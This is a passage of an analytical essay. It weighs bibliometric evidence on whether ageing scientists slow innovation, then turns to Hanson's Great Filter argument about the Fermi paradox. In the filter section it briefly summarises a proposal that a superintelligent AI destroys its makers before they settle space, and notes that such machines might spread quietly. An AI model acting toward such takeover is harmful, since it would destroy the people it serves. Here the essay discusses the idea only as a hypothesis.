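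Yu and colleagues partly agree with the random-impact rule, because they found that the quality of a scientist's best work changes little over a career, though the quality of the average paper declines. Supervising more students might explain part of this decline, but it remained after they allowed for the number of papers a scientist co-wrote. Older authors also used fewer new concepts and cited older work from fewer fields. The physicists in the other study had all survived at least 20 years of selection and came from a different discipline, which may explain the rest of the disagreement.

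### Gaps in the evidence on age

Prize records leave out people who died before they could win. Nobel prizes go to living people, and the average wait is 22 years, so someone who makes a discovery at 65 may need to live to 87 to receive one. *The Process and Dynamics of the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics, 1969-2026* (2026) finds that the chance of winning the economics prize peaks at 71 or 72. Laureates' ages therefore probably understate how often old people make great discoveries. Jones's inventors are a useful check because the almanacs list each invention in the year it appeared, and the inventors' ages rose in much the same way as laureates' ages.

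Prize records also omit the years in which a laureate tried and failed. They leave out most members of a team as well, and the share of authors on Nobel-winning papers who received no prize rose from 27% to 76% over the century. If committees mostly reward the senior author, part of the rise in age reflects who gets the credit. The Nobel Prize also tends to go to work that lays a foundation for later research, while major prizes in biology more often go to work that extends existing work, according to *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025).

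Studies that follow scientists over time have trouble separating the effects of career age, generation and calendar year, because any two of these determine the third. A biologist whose papers drew fewer citations in 2005 than in 1985 had aged by 20 years, but biology had also changed, and more recent graduates had arrived with different training. Comparing her with a 2005 beginner would control for the calendar year but would not separate the effect of her age from that of her generation. Researchers can separate the three effects only by assuming something about one of them, for example that all fields changed in the same way.

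Even a perfect separation would describe only careers of a few decades in ageing bodies, not 150 years of work with a healthy brain. If citations per paper halved over 35 years of work and kept halving at that rate, they would be at about 5% of their starting level after 150 years. If the decline stopped after the first 35 years, they would stay at 50%. If ageing caused the whole decline, citations per paper would not fall for a scientist who did not age.

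## Citation records of ageing scientists and fields

Citation counts measure how much later scientists used a paper, but not whether it replaced older work or added to it. A society of very old scientists might publish useful papers for centuries without ever replacing the ideas those papers build on. The disruption index is meant to measure replacement, and it was central to a 2026 dispute over whether scientists become less likely to replace older work as they age.

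### How the disruption index works

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised the index for patents, and Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans applied it to scientific papers in 2019. Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, give the formula as

*D* = (*i* − *j*)/(*i* + *j* + *k*),

where *i* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *j* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *k* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

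If 60 later papers cite a paper but not its references, 20 cite both, and 20 cite only its references, then *D* = (60 − 20)/(60 + 20 + 20) = 0.4. The index runs from −1 to 1, and a high score means that later authors stopped citing the older work. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA, for example, cited a rival three-stranded model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey, which biologists soon had no reason to use.

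If the 60 and the 20 were swapped, *D* would be −0.4 and the paper would count as consolidating, meaning it strengthened the work it built on. A low score does not imply poor work. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) describes a Nobel-winning paper by Davis and colleagues as a frequently cited example of consolidation.

The score also depends on things that have little to do with how readers regard the paper, as these invented variations show:

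| Change to the example | *i* | *j* | *k* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.40 |
| One of its references is famous | 60 | 20 | 920 | 0.04 |
| It has a longer reference list | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0.14 |
| The database has lost its reference list | 80 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Hardly anyone cites it or its references | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

When the paper cites a famous work, its score falls to a tenth because so many other papers cite that work, even though the paper's own readers cite as before. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) therefore treats *D* mainly as a comparison between a paper and its most-cited reference.

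### What changes over a career

*Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation*, by Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans, published in *Science* in May 2026, uses data from 1960 to 2020 on 12.5 million scientists who had at least three publications. It measures two kinds of creativity. Disruptive papers replace earlier work, while novel papers connect areas of research that nobody had connected before. As scientists' career age rose, their papers became more novel and less disruptive. Steimer (2026) describes the study for the University of Chicago in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*.

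Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the study's conclusions but report its main result. Among 64,385 scientists with careers of 40 years or more, the chance of producing a paper among the 10% most disruptive fell sharply with career age in every field. About 25% of researchers produced such papers early in their careers.

The team also found that the works a scientist cites get about one month older with each year of their career, which they call the nostalgia effect. Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site, reports that the paper a scientist cites most often typically appeared two years before the scientist's own first paper.

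The average age of a scientist's references rises by a month for each year of their career. It would rise by twelve months a year if they kept citing the same works, so the average scientist must keep replacing most of what they cite. The 300-year-old chemist imagined earlier has a career age of about 270. At a month a year, her references would be about 22 years older on average than a beginner's, compared with 270 years older if she cited only what she had read as a student. Nobody knows whether the rate would stay the same for that long. Some of the rise may also be unrelated to ageing, because the average age of references has risen across the whole of science for decades, as Larrègue and Gingras point out.

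The team's two senior members, Evans and Wu, describe their result differently. Evans told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them", while Wu told Pittwire that ageing people "are not less creative, they are just creative differently". The slow drift in references fits Wu's description better.

Earlier studies disagree about how general the drift toward citing older work is. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008), which used professors' real ages rather than their career ages, found that from the age of 41 they cited older literature as they aged. *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior* (2012) found that highly productive and collaborative researchers cited recent work whatever their age.

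Packalen and Bhattacharya's text analysis of biomedical papers, which dates ideas by when words and phrases first appeared rather than by citations, also found that younger scientists were more likely to take up new ideas. Scientists did so most in the first 10 to 15 years of their careers, according to Physics Today's *Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas* (2015). Nature News' *Young scientists lead the way on fresh ideas* (2015) reports that senior researchers published more often on hot topics when supervising someone younger. Old scientists may therefore benefit from working with younger colleagues, whom few of them would have in an ageless society.

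Older scientists also affect what younger ones cite. Cui's team compared preprints, the versions scientists post before peer review, with the published papers and concluded that older reviewers push authors towards older references. This mild form of gatekeeping would persist even if reviewers had young brains, and so would the pressure of reputation. Evans compares well-known scholars to ageing musicians whose fans want to hear the old hits, and a scientist who lived a thousand years could face that demand for centuries.

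### Fields with more older scientists

The 2026 study grew out of a preprint that also covered whole fields. In *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, Cui, Wu and Evans (2022) used a database of 241 million articles and focused on about a million scientists who had published at least ten papers over 20 years or more. The average age of these scientists' references rose from eight years to twelve over a 40-year career.

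The drift was about half a month a year in medicine and 1.7 months a year in mathematics. Mathematicians also cited the oldest work, which Cui and his co-authors attribute to the slow change in methods of proof. Old theorems remain true, so a mathematician who cites old papers may still be up to date.

For each field, the preprint measures how many of the topics in one year were new since the year before. Fields with a larger share of scientists whose career age was 20 or more renewed their topics more slowly. Cui and his co-authors fitted straight lines to this relationship across the subfields of 11 disciplines. Their lines give these rates of renewal:

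| Discipline | New topics a year if 10% of scientists are older | If 20% are older | Share of older scientists at which the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 15% | 10% | 40% |
| Medicine | 12% | 8% | 40% |
| Biology | 13% | 10% | 48% |
| Mathematics | 15% | 11% | 53% |
| Physics | 10% | 9% | 76% |

If only death ended careers, at a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, 98% of scientists would have a career age of 20 or more. All 11 lines reach zero well below that share, so if they held, new topics would stop appearing. No other bibliometric evidence comes as close to predicting a complete halt.

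However, the lines describe fields in which older scientists are a minority. In 2015 they made up 13% of computer scientists and 23% of social scientists. Renewal might instead fall by a constant proportion for each extra percentage point of older scientists. If we match this curve to the computer-science line at 13%, it stays within one percentage point of the line for shares between 5% and 20%, so the two would be hard to distinguish with present-day data. But if 98% of scientists were older, the curve would leave about 4% of today's rate of renewal, which is a drastic slowdown but not a complete halt.

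Both forecasts also assume that older scientists cause the slow renewal. But a field that has run out of questions may attract fewer students, and new money may bring in both young people and new topics. To see which change came first, Cui and his co-authors tested whether the past share of older scientists improved a forecast of topic renewal beyond what past renewal already predicted, and then ran the test in reverse. With figures from the previous year, the share of older scientists helped predict renewal in all 11 disciplines, while renewal helped predict the share of older scientists in six. With two years of figures, the counts were ten and four.

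Ageing therefore tends to come before the slowdown, but something else could still cause both. For example, universities might see that a field is in decline and stop hiring several years before its supply of topics runs down. Cui and his co-authors write in the preprint that they "cannot identify causal mechanisms". The evidence is weaker for their conclusion that individual scientists' references age faster in older fields, because their model compares only 11 fields and the estimated effect could be due to chance (*p* = 0.17).

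They also found that scientists criticise others' work more as they age. A language model sorted 236 million citations by purpose, and the team classed as critical any that compared or contrasted findings. The share of a scientist's papers with at least one such citation rose by about 15% over 30 years, and the scientists cited this way were younger than those citing them more often than expected by chance. But many comparisons are not criticisms, as when a chemist reports a higher yield than a colleague's.

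For the later study, an annotator labelled 20,000 citations by hand, and the team counted only those that challenged or questioned the cited work or explicitly expressed a different view. Two senior scientists checked a random sample of 100 labels and judged 89% correct. This is a better measure, although "a different view" still includes polite disagreement.

In the preprint, scientists in fields with more older people criticised others less, which the team attributes to a shortage of new work to criticise. An ageless society might therefore have very little open conflict between generations, but this would not show that its scientists were open-minded.

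### The test of compulsory retirement

In the 2026 study, Cui and colleagues went further than the preprint and made a causal claim. Using Britain for comparison, they concluded that the end of compulsory retirement in American universities in 1994 had caused American scientists to cite older literature.

Larrègue and Gingras dispute this. The estimated difference between the two countries is statistically significant only for 1998 and 1999, when it is about 0.3 years. They also used the study's own data to extend the comparison to 1974–2010, and found that the age of references rose steadily in both countries, with no break after 1994. In another database, Web of Science, the average age of references for 1995 to 2024 was almost identical, at 9.9 years in Britain and 10 in the United States.

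The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. If authors cite references that are a month older with each year of their career, a difference of 0.3 years would require the average career age of American authors to rise by about 3.6 years relative to British authors. Some professors over 70 keeping their jobs could hardly cause such a rise within five years. The effect would be plausible only if those professors changed what many younger colleagues cited.

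Larrègue and Gingras also point out that France, Germany and Switzerland still have compulsory retirement for professors, yet do not score higher on disruption than the United States. The comparison is crude because the countries differ in many other ways, but it does not support the idea that bringing back compulsory retirement at 70 would make science more disruptive.

### Does the index measure overturned ideas?

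Larrègue and Gingras' strongest evidence in their critique comes from the study's comparison of countries. Cui and colleagues report that countries with younger scientists, such as China and India, tend to produce more disruptive work than the United States and Britain. Larrègue and Gingras used the study's data to identify the countries it had left unlabelled. Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest, with positive disruption scores for 57.5% and 56% of their papers. India ranked 26th with 34.3%, and China 66th with 26.9%.

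Scientists in Iraq, Nigeria and China had almost the same average career age, between 5.2 and 5.5 years, so youth cannot explain why Iraq scores twice as high as China on the index. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index reflects referencing habits in small or poorly funded research systems, or a shift from international to local references. In their view, the study shows only that younger researchers cite differently from older ones.

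Their objection is decisive against using the index to rank countries. It is weaker against using it to follow one scientist over time, because most scientists do not move between national systems. But referencing habits can also change within a career. For example, a scientist who has read more may cite more, and a longer reference list can lower the score without any change in the paper's ideas.

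Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, examined this effect in 47 million publications. The average disruption score fell steeply as reference lists lengthened, turned negative at about 11 references and levelled off near zero after about 30. The same pattern appeared when they shuffled the citations at random, which removed any real disruption. They were studying team size, but their argument would apply equally to age if older scientists write longer reference lists.

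The reply, *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), reports no consistent trend in *D* with reference list length among papers with the same number of authors. Zhou and colleagues compared eight versions of the index in 10.7 million papers and found that *D* fell as lists lengthened, but they did not hold team size constant. Until someone compares older and younger scientists' papers with reference lists of the same length, we cannot tell how much of the decline with age is explained by list length.

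Papers without references are a more extreme case, because they have no *j* or *k* and a single citation gives them the maximum score of 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst and colleagues argued that this explains the well-known finding that papers have become less disruptive since 1945. Databases contain many older papers with missing reference lists, and these raise the average score for earlier decades.

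Park, Leahey and Funk, who had reported the decline, recalculated it without such papers in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). The average still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that a fifth of the records they could match in Holst and colleagues' data were not research, and that the data included 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 children's books by Dr Seuss.

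However, Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers that the database listed as having no references and found that 93 did have them. Park and colleagues reply that Web of Science, the database they had used, recorded the references correctly for 45 of the 48 papers that appeared in both databases.

This exchange is about changes between decades, but it also affects measurements of changes over careers. A scientist who began in 1960 wrote her early papers in years with more faulty records and higher average scores, and her late papers when scores were lower for everyone. Her scores could therefore fall even if age made no difference. The preprint groups scientists by the decade in which they started, but this does not remove the problem, because the members of each group still grow older over the same years. Studies need to compare her with younger scientists publishing in the same year.

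Some papers without references did start something new. Park and colleagues give the example of the 1935 paper by Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, which introduced what is now called quantum entanglement. Einstein was 56 and meant the paper as an argument that quantum mechanics was incomplete. Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* (2026) quotes Cui and colleagues, who use him as an example of a great scientist who turned "from disruptor to gatekeeper". Yet the 1935 paper, his most famous attack on the new physics, would score 1, the maximum, because it has no references.

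*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 105 studies of trends over time, most of which report a decline. Some did not use citations, including studies of car models, the wording of patents and Brazilian forró music. The sample is not neutral, because the team, which includes Park, Leahey and Funk, found most of the studies by looking for work that cited four papers, two of them co-written by its own members. But if cars and music also become less disruptive, the ageing of scientists cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps any field has more to build on as it matures, and so has less need to start afresh.

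A high score may also mean something other than replacement. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, which Evans co-wrote, separates two reasons for citing a paper without its references. The citing paper may treat the earlier one as a foundation, or it may simply use it, which the study calls generalisation. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, does both. It cites an earlier type of network together with many of its later versions, to place itself in that line of research, and it cites a technique called layer normalisation on its own because it uses it.

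About 74% of the citations that count as disruptive turned out to be generalisation, meaning they came from papers that cited neither the cited paper's references nor any of the work that had built on it. A popular piece of software can therefore score well without overturning anything, because its users in distant fields never had a reason to cite what came before it. A fall in a scientist's disruption score could mean that she now founds fewer lines of research, which would be a far more serious sign of stagnation, or only that she writes fewer papers that other fields use.

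Zhou and colleagues tested the index directly by asking whether it could pick out papers that experts had honoured. If an index is useful, an honoured paper should usually score higher than a randomly chosen one. A result of 0.5 would be no better than tossing a coin:

| How often an honoured paper scores higher | Disruption index | Huang and Xie's version | Number of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
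| Turing Award (computing) | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Lasker Awards (medicine) | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Nobel Prize | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| *Physical Review* Milestones | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The standard index did little better than chance for Nobel-winning papers and much worse than chance for two of the other groups. Huang and Xie's version, which compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results, did far better, but a plain citation count did better than either. Their index also rises with the length of the reference list and gives review articles, which summarise earlier work, higher disruption scores than original research.

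Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prize-winning paper need not overturn anything, which makes this test harsh. They also found that the standard index tends to rise as a paper gets older. For more than 60% of papers, it was higher ten years after publication than after five. A study that counted all citations to date would therefore make recent papers, including those by older scientists, look less disruptive than they will eventually seem.

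These objections do not undermine the evidence that older scientists cite older work and adopt new terms later, because that evidence does not depend on the index. They matter more for the claim that older scientists overturn fewer ideas, which depends on it heavily.

### Scientists who keep changing fields

Kuhn thought that innovators were either young or new to their field, and most scientists today are both early in their careers. To separate the effects of youth and newness, we need people who enter new fields when they are old. Lin and colleagues studied 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. They ranked them by how readily they changed fields, split them into four equal groups and tracked how often each group's papers were among the 5% most disruptive. They counted each paper's citations over ten years, so that older papers did not have more time to be cited.

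Disruption declined with career age in all four groups. But throughout their careers, the generalists (the quarter who changed fields most readily) were more disruptive than the specialists (the quarter who changed least). By the end, the generalists were about as disruptive as the specialists had been at the start.

If changing fields caused this difference, a society without ageing could make up for much of the loss of young people by encouraging scientists to switch fields. A generalist with 40 years' experience would do as well as a newly trained specialist, at least by this measure. The research on star deaths also suggests that changing topics may be enough, since most of the people who entered the stars' fields were already scientists in neighbouring ones.

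In the same data, the generalists also became less disruptive, though from a higher starting point, which suggests that moving to new topics may not completely replace new people. Baten (2025) studied more than 28 million articles and found that teams with a larger share of beginners, people publishing for the first time, scored as more disruptive. An old scientist who enters a new field brings habits from the last one that a beginner does not have. But beginners differ from their seniors in other ways, such as the time they have for reading and laboratory work, and people who lived for centuries could have that time again.

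Lin and colleagues did not assign scientists to change fields, so those who did may already have been unusual. Curiosity or a dislike of orthodoxy could lead someone both to change fields and to write disruptive papers. If so, pushing a contented specialist into a new subject would leave them inexperienced without making their work more disruptive. Breakthroughs could also lead to field changes, because a scientist who has made one finds it easier to be accepted and funded in another field.

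The sample makes this problem worse because it contains only people who kept publishing for 40 years. It leaves out anyone who gave up research after failing to establish themselves in a new field. A society that urged everyone to change fields would have to count those failures too.

Part of the difference may come from how the index is calculated. Generalists wrote a larger share of their papers alone, and Huang and Xie found that single authors cite fewer works, which tends to raise the score. Because generalists work across several fields, they may also write more papers that other fields cite without also citing the works those papers build on, which the index counts as disruption.

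Lin and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation, that generalists do better only because they combine knowledge from many fields. Papers that cited more fields were less disruptive, and teams of generalists still wrote more disruptive papers than teams of specialists that cited the same number of fields. Lin and colleagues think the advantage comes from repeatedly being a newcomer, which loosens a scientist's attachment to the literature of their training. Generalists' preference for more recent references fits that explanation, but people who had always been less attached to what their teachers taught them would show the same preference.

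They also found that scientists resemble their doctoral supervisors in how readily they change fields. If students learn this readiness from their supervisors, universities could teach it. But students may choose supervisors who are like themselves, which would produce the same resemblance.

A funding agency could settle the question by offering established scientists several years' support to move to a new field, choosing recipients at random from the applicants, and comparing their later work with that of the rejected applicants. Independent experts would have to judge the work because the index is flawed. The trial could start now because it needs only mid-career scientists, but it could not show what happens when someone changes fields for the tenth time.

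According to Lin and colleagues' formula, even generalists enter new fields less and less often as they publish more papers. An ageless generalist might return to a subject after 200 years and find it so changed that it counted as new. But someone would have had to change it in the meantime, and if the preprint is right about fields full of older scientists, those who stayed in the field would have changed it slowly.

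## The Great Filter argument and what the empty sky shows

The evidence so far is about whether science would slow down if people stopped ageing. The two-step argument also assumes that the empty sky needs explaining, and that the explanation is something that happens to civilisations after they reach our level.

### The Fermi paradox

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where everybody was, meaning visitors from other worlds. His question became shorthand for the conflict between the apparent ease with which civilisations could arise and spread and the absence of any sign of them. Fermi himself stated no paradox. Ian Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, credits David Viewing with first spelling it out in 1975. (Ian Crawford works at Birkbeck College in London and is not the Jason Crawford who writes The Roots of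 Progress.)

The conflict comes from the ages of planets. Rocky planets in our galaxy are about 7 billion years old on average. If technology usually takes as long to evolve as it did on Earth, the average civilisation would have appeared about 2.5 billion years before ours. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates in *Where Are They?* (2008) that self-copying probes could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years at a tenth of the speed of light, or about 20 million years at a hundredth. Even the slower journey would take less than 1% of that head start.

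Ian Crawford argues that the lack of alien visitors is much harder to explain than the lack of signals. On the very optimistic assumption that one civilisation arises in the galaxy every year and lasts 1,000 years, about 1,000 would exist today. The nearest would probably be several thousand light years away, so we could easily have missed their signals. But about 10 billion would have existed over the galaxy's history, and none of them ever took over the Earth.

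### Hanson's argument

In *The Great Filter* (1998), Hanson turned the paradox into an argument about our own future. He listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space:

1. a suitable star system
2. something that copies itself, such as the molecule RNA
3. simple cells
4. complex cells
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
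8. our present stage
9. a colonising expansion

Hanson expects a civilisation that can travel between the stars to do so eventually, because only a few people need to be willing. Life on Earth has spread into every place it could use, and groups that spread come to outnumber those that stay. When imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, rival peoples carried on exploring. Colonists would also change the places they settled, for example by surrounding a star with solar collectors built from its asteroids. Yet astronomers can explain the Solar System, nearby stars and other galaxies quite well without assuming any such engineering. Hanson concludes that no star in the visible universe has yet produced such an expansion, so at least one of the nine steps must be far less likely than it looks.

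The fossil record doesn't rule out very unlikely steps in our past. Hanson explains why with the example of a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so he almost always fails. In the rare cases when he succeeds, the two hardest locks take about 14 minutes each, although one is ten times harder than the other. The chance of opening a very hard lock within a short time *t* is about *ft*, where *f* is smaller for harder locks. For such locks, the difficulty affects how often the burglar succeeds but not how the hour is divided when he does. In the same way, a step that took 300 million years on Earth might typically take 30 billion years.

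Hanson uses these figures to show how a filter could be large enough. He supposes nine hard biological steps (not the same as the nine stages in his list), each with about a 1% chance of happening in the time available. He adds a 1% chance that a star can support life and a 1% chance that a civilisation like ours neither destroys itself nor bans colonisation for good. The chance of passing all eleven is 0.01<sup>11</sup>, or 10<sup>−22</sup>, and the visible universe has about 10<sup>22</sup> stars, so we would expect roughly one success. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in a symposium paper also called *The Great Filter*, say that time would be the filter in that case.

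### Behind us or ahead of us

Our observations fix the size of the whole filter, so the easier the steps behind us were, the harder the ones ahead must be. This is why Bostrom hopes Mars is lifeless. If life had started independently on two planets of one solar system, it would probably have started on millions of other planets in the galaxy, and the origin of life could not be the filter.

Suppose we had attributed a factor of one in a million to the origin of life, and then found life on another planet. Other steps would have to account for that factor. Some of them could still be behind us. Complex cells, for example, took about 1.8 billion years to evolve from simple ones, and as far as we know they did so only once. A fossil resembling a small mammal would be much worse news than a microbe, because it would show that nearly all the past steps were easy. These conclusions depend on the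 life having started independently. If it had travelled from one planet to the other, Hanson notes, we would know little more than before.

Our own existence does not show that the past steps were easy. Every civilisation finds itself on a planet where intelligent life evolved, whether that happens on one planet in ten or one in a million billion.

Hanson would see a radio signal from another civilisation as bad news, because it would show that life often reaches the radio stage and yet nobody has expanded. Wilman and colleagues think that finding technology to be as common as life would be encouraging, because it would show that civilisations can last. Both can be right, because a civilisation can survive without expanding. One that lived peacefully around a single star for a billion years would have avoided extinction without getting past the Great Filter.

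### What a future filter would have to do

If *N* civilisations reached our level early enough to have spread to us by now, and each had a chance *p* of spreading, the expected number that spread is *Np*. Hanson argues that this number cannot be much more than one. If there were a million such civilisations in our galaxy, each could have had at most about a one-in-a-million chance of spreading.

| Civilisations that reached our level | Largest chance each could have had of spreading | Expanding civilisations expected if 99% fail |
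|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 10,000 |
| 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 100 million |

These limits are approximate. If the expected number of expanding civilizations is one, there is a 37% chance that there are none, and if it is three, that chance falls to 5%. An empty galaxy therefore rules out a chance of three in a million with reasonable confidence, but not a chance of one in a million.

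A future filter has to stop almost every civilisation. Bostrom thinks asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes are poor candidates because some civilisations would escape them by luck. A better candidate would be a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and that nearly always leads to disaster. Hanson makes the same objection to astronomers who suggested that advanced civilisations lose interest in growth. Some might, but the theory works only if all but a tiny fraction do, and he found no reason in the astronomers' work to expect that. If travel between stars were physically impossible, that would stop every civilisation, whereas a social cause would have to take effect separately in each one.

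The filter also has to be permanent. Overcoming Bias' *Two Types of Future Filters* distinguishes a filter from a delay. The Earth should remain able to support life for another 1.5 billion years. Even a disaster that killed most many-celled life would probably leave complex cells and sexual reproduction intact, and Hanson thinks evolution would then have time to produce big brains and something like humans again. Such a disaster would only delay expansion. Bostrom adds that a species could fail a thousand times and still have arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago. To act as a filter, stagnation after an end to ageing would also have to be permanent.

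A filter also has to act before a civilisation spreads out. Hanson points out that a devastating war would have to come before people had dispersed across the Solar System, unless it could destroy the Sun. Wilman and colleagues discuss Garrett's 2024 proposal that artificial intelligence advances much faster than space travel. On this view, a superintelligent system would destroy its makers within 100 to 200 years after they became a technological civilisation, before they had settled other planets.

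Finally, the filter must leave nothing behind that we would have noticed. Garrett's proposal may fail this test, because the artificial intelligence could spread in place of its makers. Wilman and colleagues note that machines would cope with long interstellar journeys better than living things. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (Dougan, 2026) proposes a different filter, depopulation, but has the same problem. Dougan suggests that machines would never become conscious and would stop working once their makers had died out. But Bostrom's probes would only have to copy themselves, which may not require consciousness. A civilisation that survived but stayed at home would pass the test easily, since we could hardly detect it.

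### A government that forbids expansion

Hanson attributes most proposed disasters, such as wars, to too little coordination, because a strong enough world government might have prevented them. In *Two Types of Future Filters* he adds the opposite danger, that a world government might forbid expansion for as long as life survived, either by suppressing the technology or by banning its use. Its motive would be that colonists around other stars would be beyond its control and might eventually become more powerful than it.

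Nobody has to die for this filter to work. The evolutionary argument for expansion doesn't rule it out, because groups that want to spread cannot outnumber the rest if nobody is allowed to leave. Hanson admits that the scenario is not very likely and that it is hard to imagine such a ban lasting, but he thinks the same of disasters that kill all life. He ended up about equally worried about both.

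The ban would have to almost never lapse. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of lapsing each year, it would have lapsed on 63% of planets after a million years. For all but one in a million civilisations to stay at home for a billion years, the yearly chance would have to be about one in a million billion. Something would therefore have to make expansion permanently impossible, for example by destroying the knowledge or resources it needs.

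### Reasons to doubt that the filter is ahead

The case for a filter in our future depends on many civilisations having reached our level. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that we have no good reason to be confident that many have. Most estimates of the number of civilisations use the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions, such as the share of planets where life begins, and by the average lifetime of a detectable civilisation. People usually enter a single best guess for each factor, which hides how little they know.

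Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the mistake with nine unknown factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the chance of a civilisation per star is 0.1<sup>9</sup>, or one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of an empty one is about 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>. But if we draw the nine factors at random, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low values can make the product tiny.

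They then did the same with realistic ranges. The largest uncertainty by far was how often life begins, as they thought current knowledge allowed rates differing by a factor of 10<sup>200</sup> or more. Before considering the lack of any sign of aliens, they put the chance that we are alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Taking it into account raised these figures to 53–99.6% and 39–85%. The low figures assume only that astronomers have checked 1,000 stars and found nothing, while the high ones assume that nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy.

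The same calculation suggests that the filter is behind us. Taking the empty sky into account lowered their middle estimate of how often life begins by a factor of up to 10<sup>37</sup>, but at most roughly halved their estimate of how long civilisations last. However, they had assumed that between 1% and 100% of intelligent species become detectable, so their range excluded a social change that silences all but one in a million. They acknowledge that their conclusion could change if the fraction that become detectable were radically uncertain, or if the past steps were uncertain by less than seven powers of ten.

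Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether the past steps were improbable. They propose that the timing of complex life depended on when the Earth's surface became suitable for it, rather than on luck. If so, humans appeared roughly when conditions allowed, and similar planets could be expected to produce similar beings. This would revive the case for a future filter.

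### Expanding civilisations we cannot yet see

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) later questioned another part of the original argument, that an empty sky means nobody has expanded. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* starts from the puzzle that we seem to have arrived early. If life needs *n* hard steps, its chance of finishing them within a time *T* is proportional to *T<sup>n</sup>*. With six steps, a planet that lasts twice as long has 64 times the chance. About 95% of stars outlive the Sun, and some last 2,000 times as long, so most intelligent life should appear long after us.

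The "grabby" civilisations model explains humanity's early appearance with a deadline. Grabby civilisations expand quickly, change how the space they occupy looks and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Anyone who sees an empty sky must therefore have appeared before grabby civilisations reached them. These civilisations already hold between a third and a half of the universe, by the model's estimate.

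We would not see civilisations expanding at close to the speed of light because they would arrive soon after their light did. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that set out from a billion light years away at half the speed of light would be visible for a billion years before it reached us. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, that falls to about 110 million years. So if we could see such civilisations, they would probably be here already. Hanson and colleagues estimate that our descendants could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

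This model does not require a filter ahead of us, but it strengthens the trade-off between past and future. If grabby civilisations grow out of quiet ones like ours, we can expect even one other quiet civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 becomes grabby. To expect one there now, the figure has to be about one in 10 million, even if quiet civilisations last a million years. The expected number of quiet civilisations rises in proportion as the chance of becoming grabby falls, so a million past civilisations in our galaxy would require a chance of about one in 10 billion. This is far stricter than the one in a million worked out earlier, because grabby civilisations from other galaxies could also have reached us.

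The model assumes that there are hard steps, which Mills and colleagues deny, and that expansion is easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread while leaving little visible trace. If so, an apparently empty sky is weaker evidence that nobody has expanded.

### How little anyone has searched

Astronomers have searched for signs of alien technology more than 200 times since 1960 without a confirmed detection, according to *Undetected past contacts with technological species* (2026). In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) calculated that several large surveys had covered about 6 parts in 10<sup>18</sup> of the possible range of radio signals, counting position, frequency, strength and timing. They compare this to examining a large hot tub's worth of water from all the Earth's oceans.

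More recent limits are tighter, but only for powerful transmitters. Margot (2026), in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, reports no alien signals from more than 70,000 stars. He concludes with 95% confidence that fewer than 6.3 in 100,000 stars within 20,000 light years have a transmitter his search could detect. Such a transmitter would have to transmit towards us constantly and appear over 2,000 times as powerful as the Arecibo telescope's planetary radar. Among 10 billion stars, up to 630,000 could still have such a transmitter.

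Wilman and colleagues respond to critics who reject the idea of a Great Filter because the search for alien life has barely begun, arguing that a colonising expansion would have been obvious by now. This is a good argument about an expansion that uses up asteroids and dims stars, but a weaker one about explorers who only pass through. Wright and colleagues point out that people can reach almost anywhere on Earth within days, yet most places show no obvious sign of them. Alien machines could likewise be in the Solar System without our knowing.

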